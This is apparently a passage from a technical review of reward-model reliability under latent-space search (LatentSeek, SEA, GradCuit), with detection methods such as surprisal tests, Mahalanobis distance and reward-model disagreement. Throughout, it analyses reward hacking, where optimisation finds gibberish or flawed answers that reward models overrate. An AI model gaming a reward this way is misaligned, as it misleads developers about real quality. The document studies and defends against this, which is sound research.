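$$\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i}) + r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

Hong and colleagues describe this formula as a penalty on extreme scores, and their printed gradient for each answer is proportional to that answer's own score. But differentiating the formula gives every answer in the batch the same gradient, proportional to $m/B$, where $m$ is the batch's average score. If every pair in a batch scores 10 and −10, the average is zero and there is no penalty.

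The formula does have a useful effect over many random batches. Write $a$ for the average of the two scores in a pair. The expected penalty is then

$$\mathbb{E}[a]^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{B},$$

so training pulls the averages of all pairs towards zero. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary, and this penalty helps to fix it. It puts no direct limit on the gap within a pair. In practice the hidden-state lengths did become less spread out, but the printed explanation doesn't fully account for that.

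Their comparisons partly support the hypothesis. A loss that widens the gaps further made reward models less accurate, and one that caps the gaps sometimes helped on answers from unfamiliar models. But a loss that removes the effect of score size altogether did worse than the standard one in every test, so some of the variation in length evidently carries useful information.

With the new penalty, reward models agreed best with the gold scorer in all the tests, including those on new prompts and new models. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the strongest penalty setting raised accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. A policy trained with a reward model from a milder setting wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with the standard reward model, and its length-adjusted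 win rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the standard one.

### How much applies to latent-space search

Reward models overrate some text, including text that no person would accept. Whether latent-space search reaches it depends partly on how strongly the search optimizes the reward. Zhang and colleagues collected 512 scores for every training step, and before training, their outputs beat the GPT-5 answers only about 1% of the time in the version they tracked. GradCuit gets at most eleven judgments per question, so it is very unlikely to find such rare text. SEA and ∇-Reasoner follow the reward model's gradient, so taking only a few steps protects them less.

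SEA also penalises improbable text. In the stronger attack on the Llama-based model, gibberish scored 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. If SEA's rewards were on the same scale, then at its setting of $\alpha$ = 10 that difference would offset 263 nats of extra surprisal, or about 0.13 nats per token over 2,048 tokens. Most gibberish would easily exceed this. But the winning texts are full of repetition, and repeated fragments can have very low surprisal, so the penalty on them might be smaller than expected.

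The fluent failures are probably a better guide. REFORM's objective combines a reward and a log probability, as SEA's does, and REFORM found overrated answers among tokens to which a policy gave high probability. But that policy had learned to write bad answers. The same search might mostly find good answers if it started from a normal policy, as the results for simply raising the score suggest.

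The rewording tests are relevant to milder damage, such as LatentSeek's doubled "that that", because they show that small surface changes can reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers. But Wu and colleagues usually altered both answers in a pair, so the tests can't show whether a damaged answer would score higher or lower against an undamaged one.

A robotics experiment described by Wan and colleagues is a closer parallel to comparing searched answers with ordinary ones. It tested one verifier on recorded video and on model-generated video of the same tasks. The verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between the two, which the experimenters attribute to flaws in the generated video rather than to harder tasks.

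Retraining for latent-space search would work best with examples from the search. A developer could run the search against the reward model, have people judge the top-scoring answers, add the misjudged ones to the training data and run the search again on the new model. Wan and colleagues propose a measure that would suit this second search. It divides the improvement measured by a panel of verifiers not used in the optimisation by the improvement measured by the verifier that guided it. If a search raises the reward model's score by 2 points and the panel's by 0.5, the ratio is 0.25. A higher ratio after retraining would suggest that more of the gain is real, unless the panel makes the same mistakes as the reward model.

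## What happened when reward models guided latent-space search?

Experiments with LatentSeek, SEA and ∇-Reasoner used trained reward models to guide latent-space search, and each also graded the answers by some means other than the reward model. The reward model barely helped LatentSeek, but SEA and ∇-Reasoner beat best-of-N using one. None of the experiments compared the accuracy of the reward model's scores on searched and ordinary answers, so the evidence on reliability is mostly indirect.

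### Replacing self-scores with a reward model

In its main experiments, LatentSeek uses self-scores, where the policy grades its own answers. Li and colleagues also tried scoring answers with a mathematics reward model. They identify it only by citing the 2024 paper on Skywork-Reward, a family of open reward models, and don't say which model they used. The test used GSM8K with a prompt that asks for the working and the answer in JSON. The table gives the accuracy of five policies and includes results for a constant score of −1, which carries no information about the answer.

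| Policy | No search | Constant −1 | Reward model | Self-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 65.20% | 60.19% | 61.18% | 80.21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.31% | 29.49% | 28.28% | 44.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.41% | 64.52% | 66.64% | 85.06% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.81% | 90.67% | 91.05% | 92.72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.07% | 69.98% | 76.80% | 83.70% |
| Average | 61.56% | 62.97% | 64.79% | 77.18% |

The reward model raised average accuracy by 3.2 points over no search, but a constant score of −1 alone raised it by 1.4. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had the largest gain, the constant did slightly better than the reward model. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly benefited from the reward model's scores, and part of that benefit may come from stopping at the right time, which the search never does with the constant score.

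Li and colleagues conclude that public reward models for final answers are not yet robust enough to guide latent-space search. Their result supports only the narrower claim that one reward model was a poor guide in one set-up. The appendix with this result doesn't test the reward model on ordinary samples, and the best-of-N baselines elsewhere in the paper use self-scores rather than the reward model, so it may have been just as unhelpful on text produced without latent-space search.

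The JSON format is one of at least two other plausible explanations. Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 68% of the same problems when the prompt asks for a boxed answer, so most of its failures under the JSON prompt are probably formatting errors. A reward model may well give a high score to sound reasoning in broken JSON, which the grader marks wrong. A third of the self-score depends on whether the answer states a clear final result, which is closer to what the grader requires.

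The second is LatentSeek's stopping rule, which uses a fixed threshold. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so the search could stop too early on one problem and too late on another. The appendix doesn't explain how the reward model's scores were converted to LatentSeek's scale of −1 to 0.

When self-scores were used to pick the best of several ordinary samples with the JSON prompt, accuracy was 61.95% with three samples and 66.73% with ten, compared with 77.18% for the search. About 70% of the gap between the search and best-of-10 comes from one policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the gap is weak evidence that self-scores work better on searched text. That policy got only 8% right with ten samples, half its accuracy with a single plain answer, probably because random sampling broke the JSON even more often. On the other four policies, the search leads best-of-10 by an average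 of 3.9 points.

### How often the self-scores were right

Li and colleagues also checked the self-scores against the known answers for every sequence the search explored on GSM8K. They counted a score above −0.2 as acceptance, and the self-scores agreed with the known answers on 82.68% of sequences. This figure combines ordinary first answers with searched ones, so it can't show whether agreement falls after an edit.

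The share of sequences that came from the search also varies a lot between policies. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.14 updates per problem, so about 88% of its sequences were ordinary first answers, most of them correct. Accepting every sequence would have given between 81% and 93% agreement, so the self-scores' 90% agreement is weak evidence of their quality. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 4.59 updates, so about 82% of its sequences came from the search, and it had the lowest agreement, at 77%. Searched text may be harder to score, but a policy this small is also likely to be a poor judge of any text.

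An exact answer check shows what the search could achieve without scoring errors. Averaged over both prompts on GSM8K, accuracy was 90.2% with the exact check, 80.2% with self-scores and 67.5% with no search. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, accuracy was 75.5% with the exact check and 57.8% with self-scores. On many problems, the search therefore seems to propose a correct answer but return a wrong one because of the self-scores. When Li and colleagues allowed more updates, accuracy kept rising with the exact check, but with self-scores it rose quickly and then levelled off for a while. They attribute the plateau to scoring errors.

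The exact check needs the correct answer in advance, so in effect it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which can make a search look better than it is. In a longer run with up to 256 updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 23.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 257 different random guesses would solve about 26%. The search wasn't guessing at random, but a fair comparison would allow ordinary sampling the same number of attempts and use the same check.

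Adding Gaussian noise once, without a score to guide it, gave between 60.9% and 61.3% with the JSON prompt, compared with 61.56% for the unedited policy.

### Rewards that rose faster than accuracy

SEA's edits follow the reward gradient, so the reward model has much more influence. Yuan and colleagues used GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a small reward model that ranks near the top of RewardBench, to guide a one-billion-parameter policy. They took 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

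| Method | GSM8K reward | GSM8K accuracy | MATH reward | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | −1.44 | 32.0% | 6.19 | 27.5% |
| Best-of-8 | −1.22 | 42.5% | 4.84 | 19.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 0.47 | 46.0% | 6.49 | 15.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 1.78 | 57.0% | 7.41 | 16.0% |
| SEA | 7.28 | 58.0% | 10.83 | 32.0% |

On MATH, going from 8 to 64 samples raised the reward by 2.6 points while accuracy fell by 3.5. This looks like overoptimisation on ordinary samples, although the fall was only seven questions and could be chance. SEA had both the highest reward and the highest accuracy.

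SEA's lead over best-of-N on MATH is probably exaggerated, though. Best-of-8 scored lower than a single plain answer, but the best of eight draws can't have a lower expected score than one draw from the same distribution, so the plain answers almost certainly came from different and better decoding settings. SEA got nine more questions right out of 200 than those plain answers did.

The GSM8K results are closer to a comparison at equal quality. With the same policy, reward model and questions, SEA got 116 answers right and best-of-64 got 114, yet SEA's average reward was 5.5 points higher. Among the best-of-N results, a 3-point rise in reward accompanied a 14.5-point rise in accuracy, so a developer might have expected 5.5 more points to bring a large improvement in accuracy.

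Inflated scores would produce this pattern. If a developer pooled the two sets of answers and kept the highest-scoring one for each question, most of those kept would probably be SEA's, even though SEA's answers were no more accurate overall. But the pattern doesn't prove that the scores were inflated. SEA's answers may have had clearer working, which the reward model could reasonably prefer even at equal accuracy, and the two methods may have solved different questions.

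### Safer answers at the same score

The results on harmful requests were the opposite. Yuan and colleagues tested SEA on the 520 requests in AdvBench and used a separate classifier to label replies as harmful or safe. With a small base model as the policy, SEA reduced the share of harmful replies from 66% to 5.6%, while best-of-64 reduced it to 44%.

They also ran SEA from a single starting answer without guidance from the reward model. Its replies had an average reward of −8.21, close to the −8.07 of best-of-32, but only 31% were harmful, compared with 44% for best-of-32. One reason for the difference may be that best-of-32 picked its replies by reward, which inflates their score, while unguided SEA didn't use the score at all. With guidance and the same single start, SEA reached a reward of −6.84 and 14% harmful replies. Best-of-64 had a similar reward, −7.16, but three times the share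 of harmful replies.

This is good evidence that high scores on searched text can accompany real improvement. The reward gradient accounts for only part of that improvement, since SEA without it had already cut the harmful share by more than half. A low harmful rate also doesn't mean that the replies are good, because a garbled reply to a request for bomb instructions is probably harmless, and the classifier doesn't measure readability.

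Some of the damage is still visible in SEA's published examples. One answer about the Higgs boson describes a particle "predicted but the Standard Model", while a plain answer to the same question is grammatical. SEA's answer is more detailed, as Yuan and colleagues say. The paper doesn't give the reward for each example, so we can't tell whether the reward model lowered the score for these errors.

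Replacing the reward model with a weaker one, FsfairX-LLaMA3, raised SEA's harmful rate from 5.6% to 10.6%, still far below the unedited policy's 66%. The method therefore doesn't seem to need an excellent reward model, at least on this task. Refusals may be easy to judge, since almost any reward model trained for safety should score a refusal above compliance, even a clumsily written one. Judging a mathematical solution requires detecting small errors.

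### Does SEA avoid reward hacking?

Yuan and colleagues argue that reward hacking, meaning high scores without real quality, is no worse with SEA than with best-of-N. As evidence, they offer a win rate judged by three language models and the KL divergence from the unedited policy.

| Method | Win rate across the three judges | Reported KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 66–73% | 1.20 |
| Best-of-64 | 69–75% | 3.17 |
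| Best-of-128 | 71–76% | 3.86 |
| Best-of-256 | 71–76% | 4.55 |
| SEA | 90–93% | 3.91 |

The KL figures probably aren't comparable across methods. The best-of-N values match the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ to within rounding, so they describe whole answers, but Yuan and colleagues don't say how they estimated SEA's 3.91. If both columns were comparable, SEA would produce much better answers than best-of-128 after moving about the same distance from the policy.

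The paper also plots the divergence between SEA's optimised token distributions and the initial ones at each position of an answer. In the main example, which has about 50 positions, most values end near 5 nats and the later ones approach 8, for a total of roughly 250 nats. These values compare SEA with its starting logits instead of with what the policy would predict after the new text, so they aren't exactly the terms of a whole-answer KL. But a whole-answer KL of 3.91 would mean an average of only 0.08 nats per position, which is very hard to reconcile with 5 to 8.

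The 3.91 may be an average per token. For a 50-token answer, the total would then be about 195 nats, and best-of-N would need an N of around $10^{85}$ to match it. Or the estimate may use SEA's text after the policy has revised it, and that revision could bring the text much closer to ordinary prose. Either way, the figure doesn't establish that SEA stays as close to the policy as best-of-128 does.

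SEA ends by prompting the policy to rewrite the answer to remove repetition, finish incomplete sentences and improve fluency. The descriptions of the baselines mention no such step. If the judges compared revised answers from SEA with unrevised ones from best-of-N, some of SEA's advantage in win rate may come from the rewrite. The appendix also doesn't state which prompts the judges saw or which answers SEA had to beat.

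The judges still provide some evidence against severe reward hacking, because three different language models preferred SEA's answers and none of them had guided the search. Language models can share weaknesses with reward models, as the attacks by Bukharin and colleagues showed, but a preference this strong would be surprising if most of SEA's answers were bad. Giving best-of-N the same revision step would show how much of SEA's advantage comes from the search.

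### Two methods that put less strain on the score

GradCuit averaged 64.5% across three benchmarks, five policies and two answer formats, compared with 57.9% for a plain step-by-step answer. Majority voting among five ordinary samples, which needs no scorer, reached 62.1%. These results don't measure how reliably a reward model scores prose produced by latent-space search, because GradCuit's verifier never reads the reasoning steps.

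The comparisons in *GradCuit* help to show how much the reward score contributes. With the boxed format, average accuracy was 60.5% for plain answers, 62.0% with GradCuit's added sentence but no search, 64.2% with random edits, and 66.6% with edits that follow the gradient. *GradCuit* attributes the last 2.4 points to guidance from the reward, but the two kinds of edit also differ in size. Each random step has a total length of 0.001, while the Adam optimiser moves every number by about that much on its first step. For a dozen vectors of 3,000 numbers each, the first guided step is nearly 200 times as long as a random one. The gain may therefore come from larger edits, better directions, or both.

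*GradCuit* also includes a new run of LatentSeek, with a verifier that is given only the final answer. LatentSeek's average gain over plain answers was 2.9 points, much less than in the original experiments, partly because the model scored higher without search. On GSM8K with boxed answers, Li and colleagues reported that LatentSeek raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50% to 79%. In the new run, the same model got 82% without search and 83% with it. Much of the original gain probably came from fixing answers that failed for non-mathematical reasons, such as format or a length limit.

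∇-Reasoner uses a trained reward model, and Wang and colleagues report that it improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning by 10–40% across several policies and benchmarks. It outperformed best-of-N with up to 40.2% fewer calls to the model.

These results suggest that a reward gradient can find useful changes to an answer. They are weaker evidence that the reward model's scores are reliable, because the final comparison in ∇-Reasoner is between two mostly ordinary texts. A reward model could compare such texts well and still fail badly on fully optimised text.

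### A parallel from video generation

A clearer case of scores rising while quality falls comes from video. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a frozen reward model that reads the generator's internal vectors before they become images. Over 1,000 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and a measure of image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2.

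The reward model also scored generated video increasingly higher than real video. At the start, generated samples averaged 0.67 and real ones 0.55. After 1,000 steps, the averages were 0.78 and 0.54. Without an extra training term that kept the generator close to real data, the collapse was much faster, with visible blurring after about 15 steps.

Not every quality measure reflected the damage. A score for how consistent the subject looks from frame to frame rose from 96.4 to 97.6, because the subject changes little in a nearly still video. Perplexity can mislead in a similar way on repetitive text.

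Su and colleagues avoided the collapse by repeatedly retraining the last part of the reward model on the generator's current output and on pairs of real videos, with one video in each pair labelled as preferred. This supports the idea that the frozen reward model failed because it had never learned from the output the generator produced during training. They also changed the generator's training objective. When they retrained the reward model without that change, the generator still ended up producing nearly static videos.

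The experiment is only an analogy for text, because it changes the generator's weights over many steps, whereas latent-space search edits one answer at a time and leaves the policy unchanged. A standard reward model for text also never receives the policy's hidden states. The closest counterparts for text are the value functions in RE-Control and Pref-CTRL and the encoded states in *Latent Reward Steering*, where the scorer does receive internal vectors.

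### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would use one reward model and one policy, and compare searched with ordinary answers to the same prompts at equal true quality. It would also have to separate the effect of unusual text from the effect of selecting for a high score. Four sets of answers would allow this:

| Answers | Edited hidden states or logits? | Chosen or guided by the reward model? |
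|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary samples | No | No |
| Best-of-N | No | Yes |
| Search in random directions | Yes | No |
| Search guided by the reward model | Yes | Yes |

The random edits should be as large as the guided ones, unlike those in GradCuit. If the reward model is accurate on ordinary samples and on best-of-N but not on randomly edited answers, its errors are likely caused by unusual text. If it fails only on the guided search, the search is probably finding rare errors that random edits miss.

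Mathematics problems make the grading easy. For each prompt $x$ and each grade $q$, correct or wrong, the inflation of the score $r$ is

$$\Delta_q = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{searched}, q, x] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{ordinary}, q, x],$$

which the experimenters would then average over prompts. Suppose ordinary answers score 4 on average when correct and 1 when wrong, while searched answers score 6 and 5.5. The inflation is 2 points for correct answers and 4.5 for wrong ones. The gap between correct and wrong has also shrunk from 3 points to 0.5, so the score has probably become much worse at choosing among searched answers. A second measure would capture this directly, as the share of pairs in which a correct answer outscores a wrong one to the same prompt.

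An exact check isn't enough, because a correct result can follow garbled working. People should also rate a sample of the answers without knowing the scores or which method wrote each one. Garbled text could reveal which answers came from search, so the sample might include deliberately damaged ordinary answers. Any final rewrite, like SEA's, should apply to all four sets or to none, and the reward model should score the text before and after it.

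The search should also run at several strengths, starting from zero. Existing results give limited evidence of what would happen. Li and colleagues varied the share of the answer that LatentSeek edits from 10% to 80%, and accuracy fell for most policies once the share went above 20%. Either worse candidates or worse scores could explain the drop. *GradCuit* varied the step size by a factor of four, and its accuracy changed little. Yuan and colleagues compared 10 with 50 steps of SEA on AdvBench, and the harmful rate fell only from 4.0% to 3.9%. These results measure the quality of the final answers, but not how well scores separate good candidates from bad ones as the search gets stronger.

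The test would need more questions than SEA's 200. If the reward model ordered 80% of ordinary pairs correctly and 75% of searched pairs, detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,100 pairs of each kind, ideally from different prompts. This is feasible. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, SEA took about 9 seconds per answer on two A100 graphics processors, so 1,100 prompts at five strengths would take roughly 14 hours. A prompt can supply a pair only if it produces both correct and wrong answers, so the test would need more answers per prompt and problems of medium difficulty.

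The test should also include larger policies. The largest policy had 14 billion parameters in the LatentSeek experiments and 13 billion in SEA's. A stronger policy may recover better from a damaged opening, which would leave fewer strange passages for the reward model to misjudge. It may also write more convincing wrong answers, which could be harder to score whether or not a search produced them.

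## How can candidates the reward model cannot judge be detected?

Developers using latent-space search can try to flag doubtful candidates before choosing among them. Possible signals include the text's probability, its position in the reward model's feature space, disagreement between several reward models, and traces that the search leaves in the policy's hidden states. Researchers have tested some of these signals on ordinary samples, translated text and the output of fine-tuned policies, so the evidence for searched text is mostly indirect.

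### Why a 90% detection rate may not be enough

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates for one prompt, and 20 of them are off-distribution. A detector catches 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It flags 18 + 49 = 67 candidates, so only about a quarter of its warnings are correct. These false alarms do little harm, because 931 ordinary candidates remain. The two missed candidates can do much more harm, even though they make up only 0.2% of the remaining pool, because the search returns one of them if the reward model scores them above everything else.

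The detector therefore needs a low miss rate among the top scorers, and its average miss rate over all off-distribution candidates can be low even when the rate among top scorers is high. If all 20 outscore every ordinary candidate, and the detector catches each one independently with a probability of 90%, it misses at least one in 88% of searches, and the developer gets an off-distribution answer. Catching all 20 in 95% of searches would take a detection rate of 99.7%. If only one of the 20 has a winning score, 90% may be adequate, unless that candidate is harder to catch than the rest. It may be, since text that fools a reward model may resemble good answers in the same features that the detector measures.

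A developer could filter the candidates for a few hundred prompts and grade the highest-scoring one left for each prompt, to estimate how often a wrongly scored answer passes the filter and ranks first. Grading also avoids counting every off-distribution answer as a failure, because a reward model can score unusual text correctly.

### Text that is too surprising or too predictable

The cheapest signal is the average surprisal per token under the reference model, compared with ordinary answers to the same prompt:

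$$\bar s(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad z = \frac{\bar s(y) - m}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer, and $m$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\bar s$ over ordinary answers of similar length. If $\bar s$ is roughly normal, a rule that flags every answer with $z$ above 2 or below −2 will flag about 5% of ordinary answers.

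The lower limit is meant to catch repetition such as "like, like, like", which is so predictable that it would pass a test with only an upper limit. The high-scoring gibberish that Kwa and colleagues found, at 10 nats per token, would exceed the upper limit.

Suppose every position in a 40-token answer has the same choice as the house prompt: "quiet" at 73%, "old" at 27% and "purple" at 0.07%. Ordinary answers then average 0.59 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.075. A single "purple" in an otherwise typical answer gives $z$ = 2.2, barely over the limit. An answer that always takes the most probable token averages 0.31 nats and gets $z$ = −3.6, although nothing is wrong with it. A developer should therefore decode the ordinary answers by the same rule as the search, or the lower limit may flag nearly everything.

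Even a two-sided test can miss an answer that is too surprising in one part and too predictable in another. The broken answer described earlier, with 20 strange tokens followed by 80 repetitive ones, averages 1.08 nats per token, so it passes easily if ordinary answers average 1.1. Testing each stretch of 20 tokens separately would catch it, because the first stretch is far too surprising and the other four are far too predictable. However, this also raises more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per stretch, five independent stretches would flag 23% of ordinary answers, so each stretch needs a stricter limit.

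Surprisal can't detect fluent answers that the reward model overrates, for much the same reason that perplexity fails to detect incoherence. It also measures distance from the policy rather than from the reward model's training data. It is weaker evidence on text from SEA and ∇-Reasoner, because their objectives already reward high log probability. The detection studies below use other signals, so it's unclear how often surprisal would detect an overrated answer.

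### What the scores alone can reveal

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) published an early study of reward models on unfamiliar text, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a small open reward model, trained to compare English summaries, after translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both.

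They also measured calibration, meaning whether a model is right 80% of the time when its predicted probability is 80%. Translating the responses raised the average calibration error from 14.5 to 20.0 points. In a second experiment, they inserted, deleted or replaced random words. As the damage increased, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence. With heavier damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the undamaged text. If this pattern holds for latent-space search, mildly odd text may be more dangerous than obvious nonsense, because the reward model's confidence remains high.

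To detect the shift, LeVine and colleagues used an energy score computed from the two rewards in a pair:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

A higher energy score is supposed to indicate less familiar text. With translated responses, the area under the ROC curve was 72.8%, which is the probability that the score ranks a random translated pair as less familiar than a random English one. Guessing would give 50%. If the paper's other measure follows the usual convention, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of English pairs would miss about 71% of pairs with translated responses. At that miss rate, the detector in the 1,000-candidate example would catch about 6 of the 20 instead of 18.

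The energy score has a worse problem on searched text, because raising either reward lowers $S$ and makes an overrated answer look more familiar than a correctly scored one. Adding a constant to both rewards also changes $S$, even though the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary. An energy score may therefore detect damaged text that the reward model scores low, but the search is unlikely to return such text.

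### Distance inside the reward model

A detector with access to the reward model's internal features can check whether they look unusual. Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The vector $h$ holds the answer's features, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the features over ordinary answers. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer 2 units from the mean along the first feature has $D$ = 2, while an answer 1 unit away along the second has $D$ = 10. If the features are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, 14% of ordinary answers have a $D$ of at least 2, and practically none have a $D$ of at least 10.

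Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, applied this test to policies during reinforcement learning. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a representation trained to keep only information that helps predict preferences. They estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from answers written before reinforcement learning and flagged later answers that would be less than 1% likely under the chi-squared distribution. Across four policies and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further from $\mu$ than normal ones. Euclidean and cosine distance did not clearly separate the two groups in the setting where they compared all three measures.

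This is encouraging, but GPT-4 identified the hacked answers from a list of known faults, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so it might have missed less familiar kinds of overrated answer. Miao and colleagues also found that the method did not work on a standard reward model, where the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A developer therefore can't assume the test will work on an off-the-shelf reward model.

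The number of features may be part of the reason. When a reward is a linear function of $h$, an answer whose score is $k$ standard deviations above average must have $D \ge k$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With only a few features, an extreme score therefore makes $D$ unusually large. With 4,096 features, ordinary answers already have a $D^2$ of about 4,096, give or take 90. An answer that scores 10 standard deviations above average but is otherwise typical has a $D^2$ of about 4,195, well within the normal range.

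### Using prediction error as a warning

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, treat reward hacking as an off-distribution problem and detect it without estimating a covariance matrix. They train a second network, the predictor $P_\theta$, to reproduce the hidden state $T$ that the reward model computes at a chosen layer. The training text consists of ordinary answers from the policy and needs no preference labels. On familiar answers the predictor should be accurate, so a large error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar. The selection rule, which they call caution, subtracts this error from the reward:

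$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Before combining the two terms, they rescaled each to have mean 0 and variance 1 on ordinary answers. They tested the rule with best-of-N, using a 3-billion-parameter policy and up to 512 samples. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training problems. The table gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

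| What selects the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Low prediction error only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

These results are especially useful because they measure the quality of the selected answer, which the average detection rate doesn't. On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline at large N. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model seems to have scored answers poorly on those sets, and a detector can't correct that.

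Detection worked better when the predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's features than when it learned to reproduce the output of a random network. At the same penalty strength, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with the random network. Larger predictors halved the prediction error, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78–80% instead of 81–82%. Yu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor also learns to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

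In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. The solution also lacked the final answer line that the prompt required, so some of the gain may come from the detector recognising answers in the wrong format, which is useful but much easier than recognising wrong reasoning.

These results may overstate the protection because all the candidates were ordinary samples. A search that followed the gradient of the cautious score could be directed toward text with both a high reward and a low prediction error.

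### When several reward models disagree

A more common approach scores each answer with $K$ reward models and measures how far the scores spread:

$$U(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the $K$ scores. The scores need a common scale first. If one of two models gives every answer to a prompt 5 points more than the other, $U$ is 3.5 for all of them, although the models agree perfectly on the ranking. Subtracting each model's average score on ordinary answers to the same prompt fixes this.

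Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Each model's score is $r_k = q + b + e_k$, where $q$ is true quality, $b$ is the shared error and $e_k$ is the error specific to that model. Subtracting the average score cancels $q$ and $b$, so the disagreement $U$ depends only on the specific errors. If three models score a nonsensical answer 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, $U$ is only 0.1.

Reward models built on the same base language model are likely to share more errors, since they start with the same features and often learn from the same comparisons. According to Bukharin and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that disagreement between reward models could help detect off-distribution answers, but that combining the models only slowed reward hacking. Shared errors would explain why combining them did not prevent it.

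However, reward models that share a base are not interchangeable. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found substantial differences between the scores of ten reward models trained on the same base, beyond what constant offsets could explain. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that changing only the base model affected performance considerably. This is a reason to mix bases, though neither result shows how often reward models with different bases overrate the same text.

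Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models signals answer quality. They trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds and compared their disagreement with the score of a gold reward model. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary samples, where disagreement was almost useless for telling good answers from bad, and −0.70 on adversarial answers from Adv-RM. The second figure probably overstates how useful disagreement is, because Adv-RM searches for answers that cause it. A latent-space search guided by one reward model does not, so both models may score the answers it finds too highly.

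The contrast suggests flagging candidates with high disagreement $U$ and ignoring small differences in it. A penalty proportional to $U$ would mostly add noise when all the candidates are ordinary.

Training several full reward models is expensive, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compares cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty. One trains several small scoring networks on top of a single language model. Another needs just one linear scoring layer and computes

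$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{h^{\top} H^{-1} h}, \qquad H = \sum_i (h_i^{c} - h_i^{r})(h_i^{c} - h_i^{r})^{\top} + \lambda I,$$

where $h_i^c$ and $h_i^r$ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers in training pair $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ keeps $H$ invertible. This resembles Mahalanobis distance, except that $H$ measures how the two answers in a pair differed. Uncertainty is high along directions in which they hardly ever differed, because the comparisons then give little information about how the score should change. In the medical example from Zhao, answers that are both long and careless would lie in such a direction if the data contained few of them.

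No method came first in every setting. The linear layer usually had the best combination of accuracy and confidence, but it fell behind the small networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. Both methods did much better when they started from a language model already trained as a reward model. *RewardUQ* evaluates the methods on benchmark pairs without optimising against them, so its ranking may not hold under a search that does.

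### Traces that only the searcher has

A latent-space search also has information that no detector can recover from the text. It can record how far it moved each hidden state, and it can carry out a re-reading test. For this test, the unmodified policy reads the decoded text, and the search compares the hidden states it computes with the edited ones. At position $t$ the two distances are

$$m_t = \lVert z'_t - z_t \rVert, \qquad d_t = \lVert z'_t - h_t(x, y'_{<t}) \rVert.$$

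$z_t$ is the original state, $z'_t$ is the edited state, and $h_t(x, y'_{<t})$ is the state the unmodified policy computes after reading the text decoded so far.

In LatentSeek, $m_t$ and $d_t$ can differ sharply. For example, an edit might turn "Los" into "New" but leave the state that decodes to "Angeles" unchanged. For that state, $m_t$ is zero, but $d_t$ is large because the unmodified policy computes a different state after "New". The re-reading test can therefore detect neighbouring tokens that no longer fit together, even when distance moved does not reveal the mismatch.

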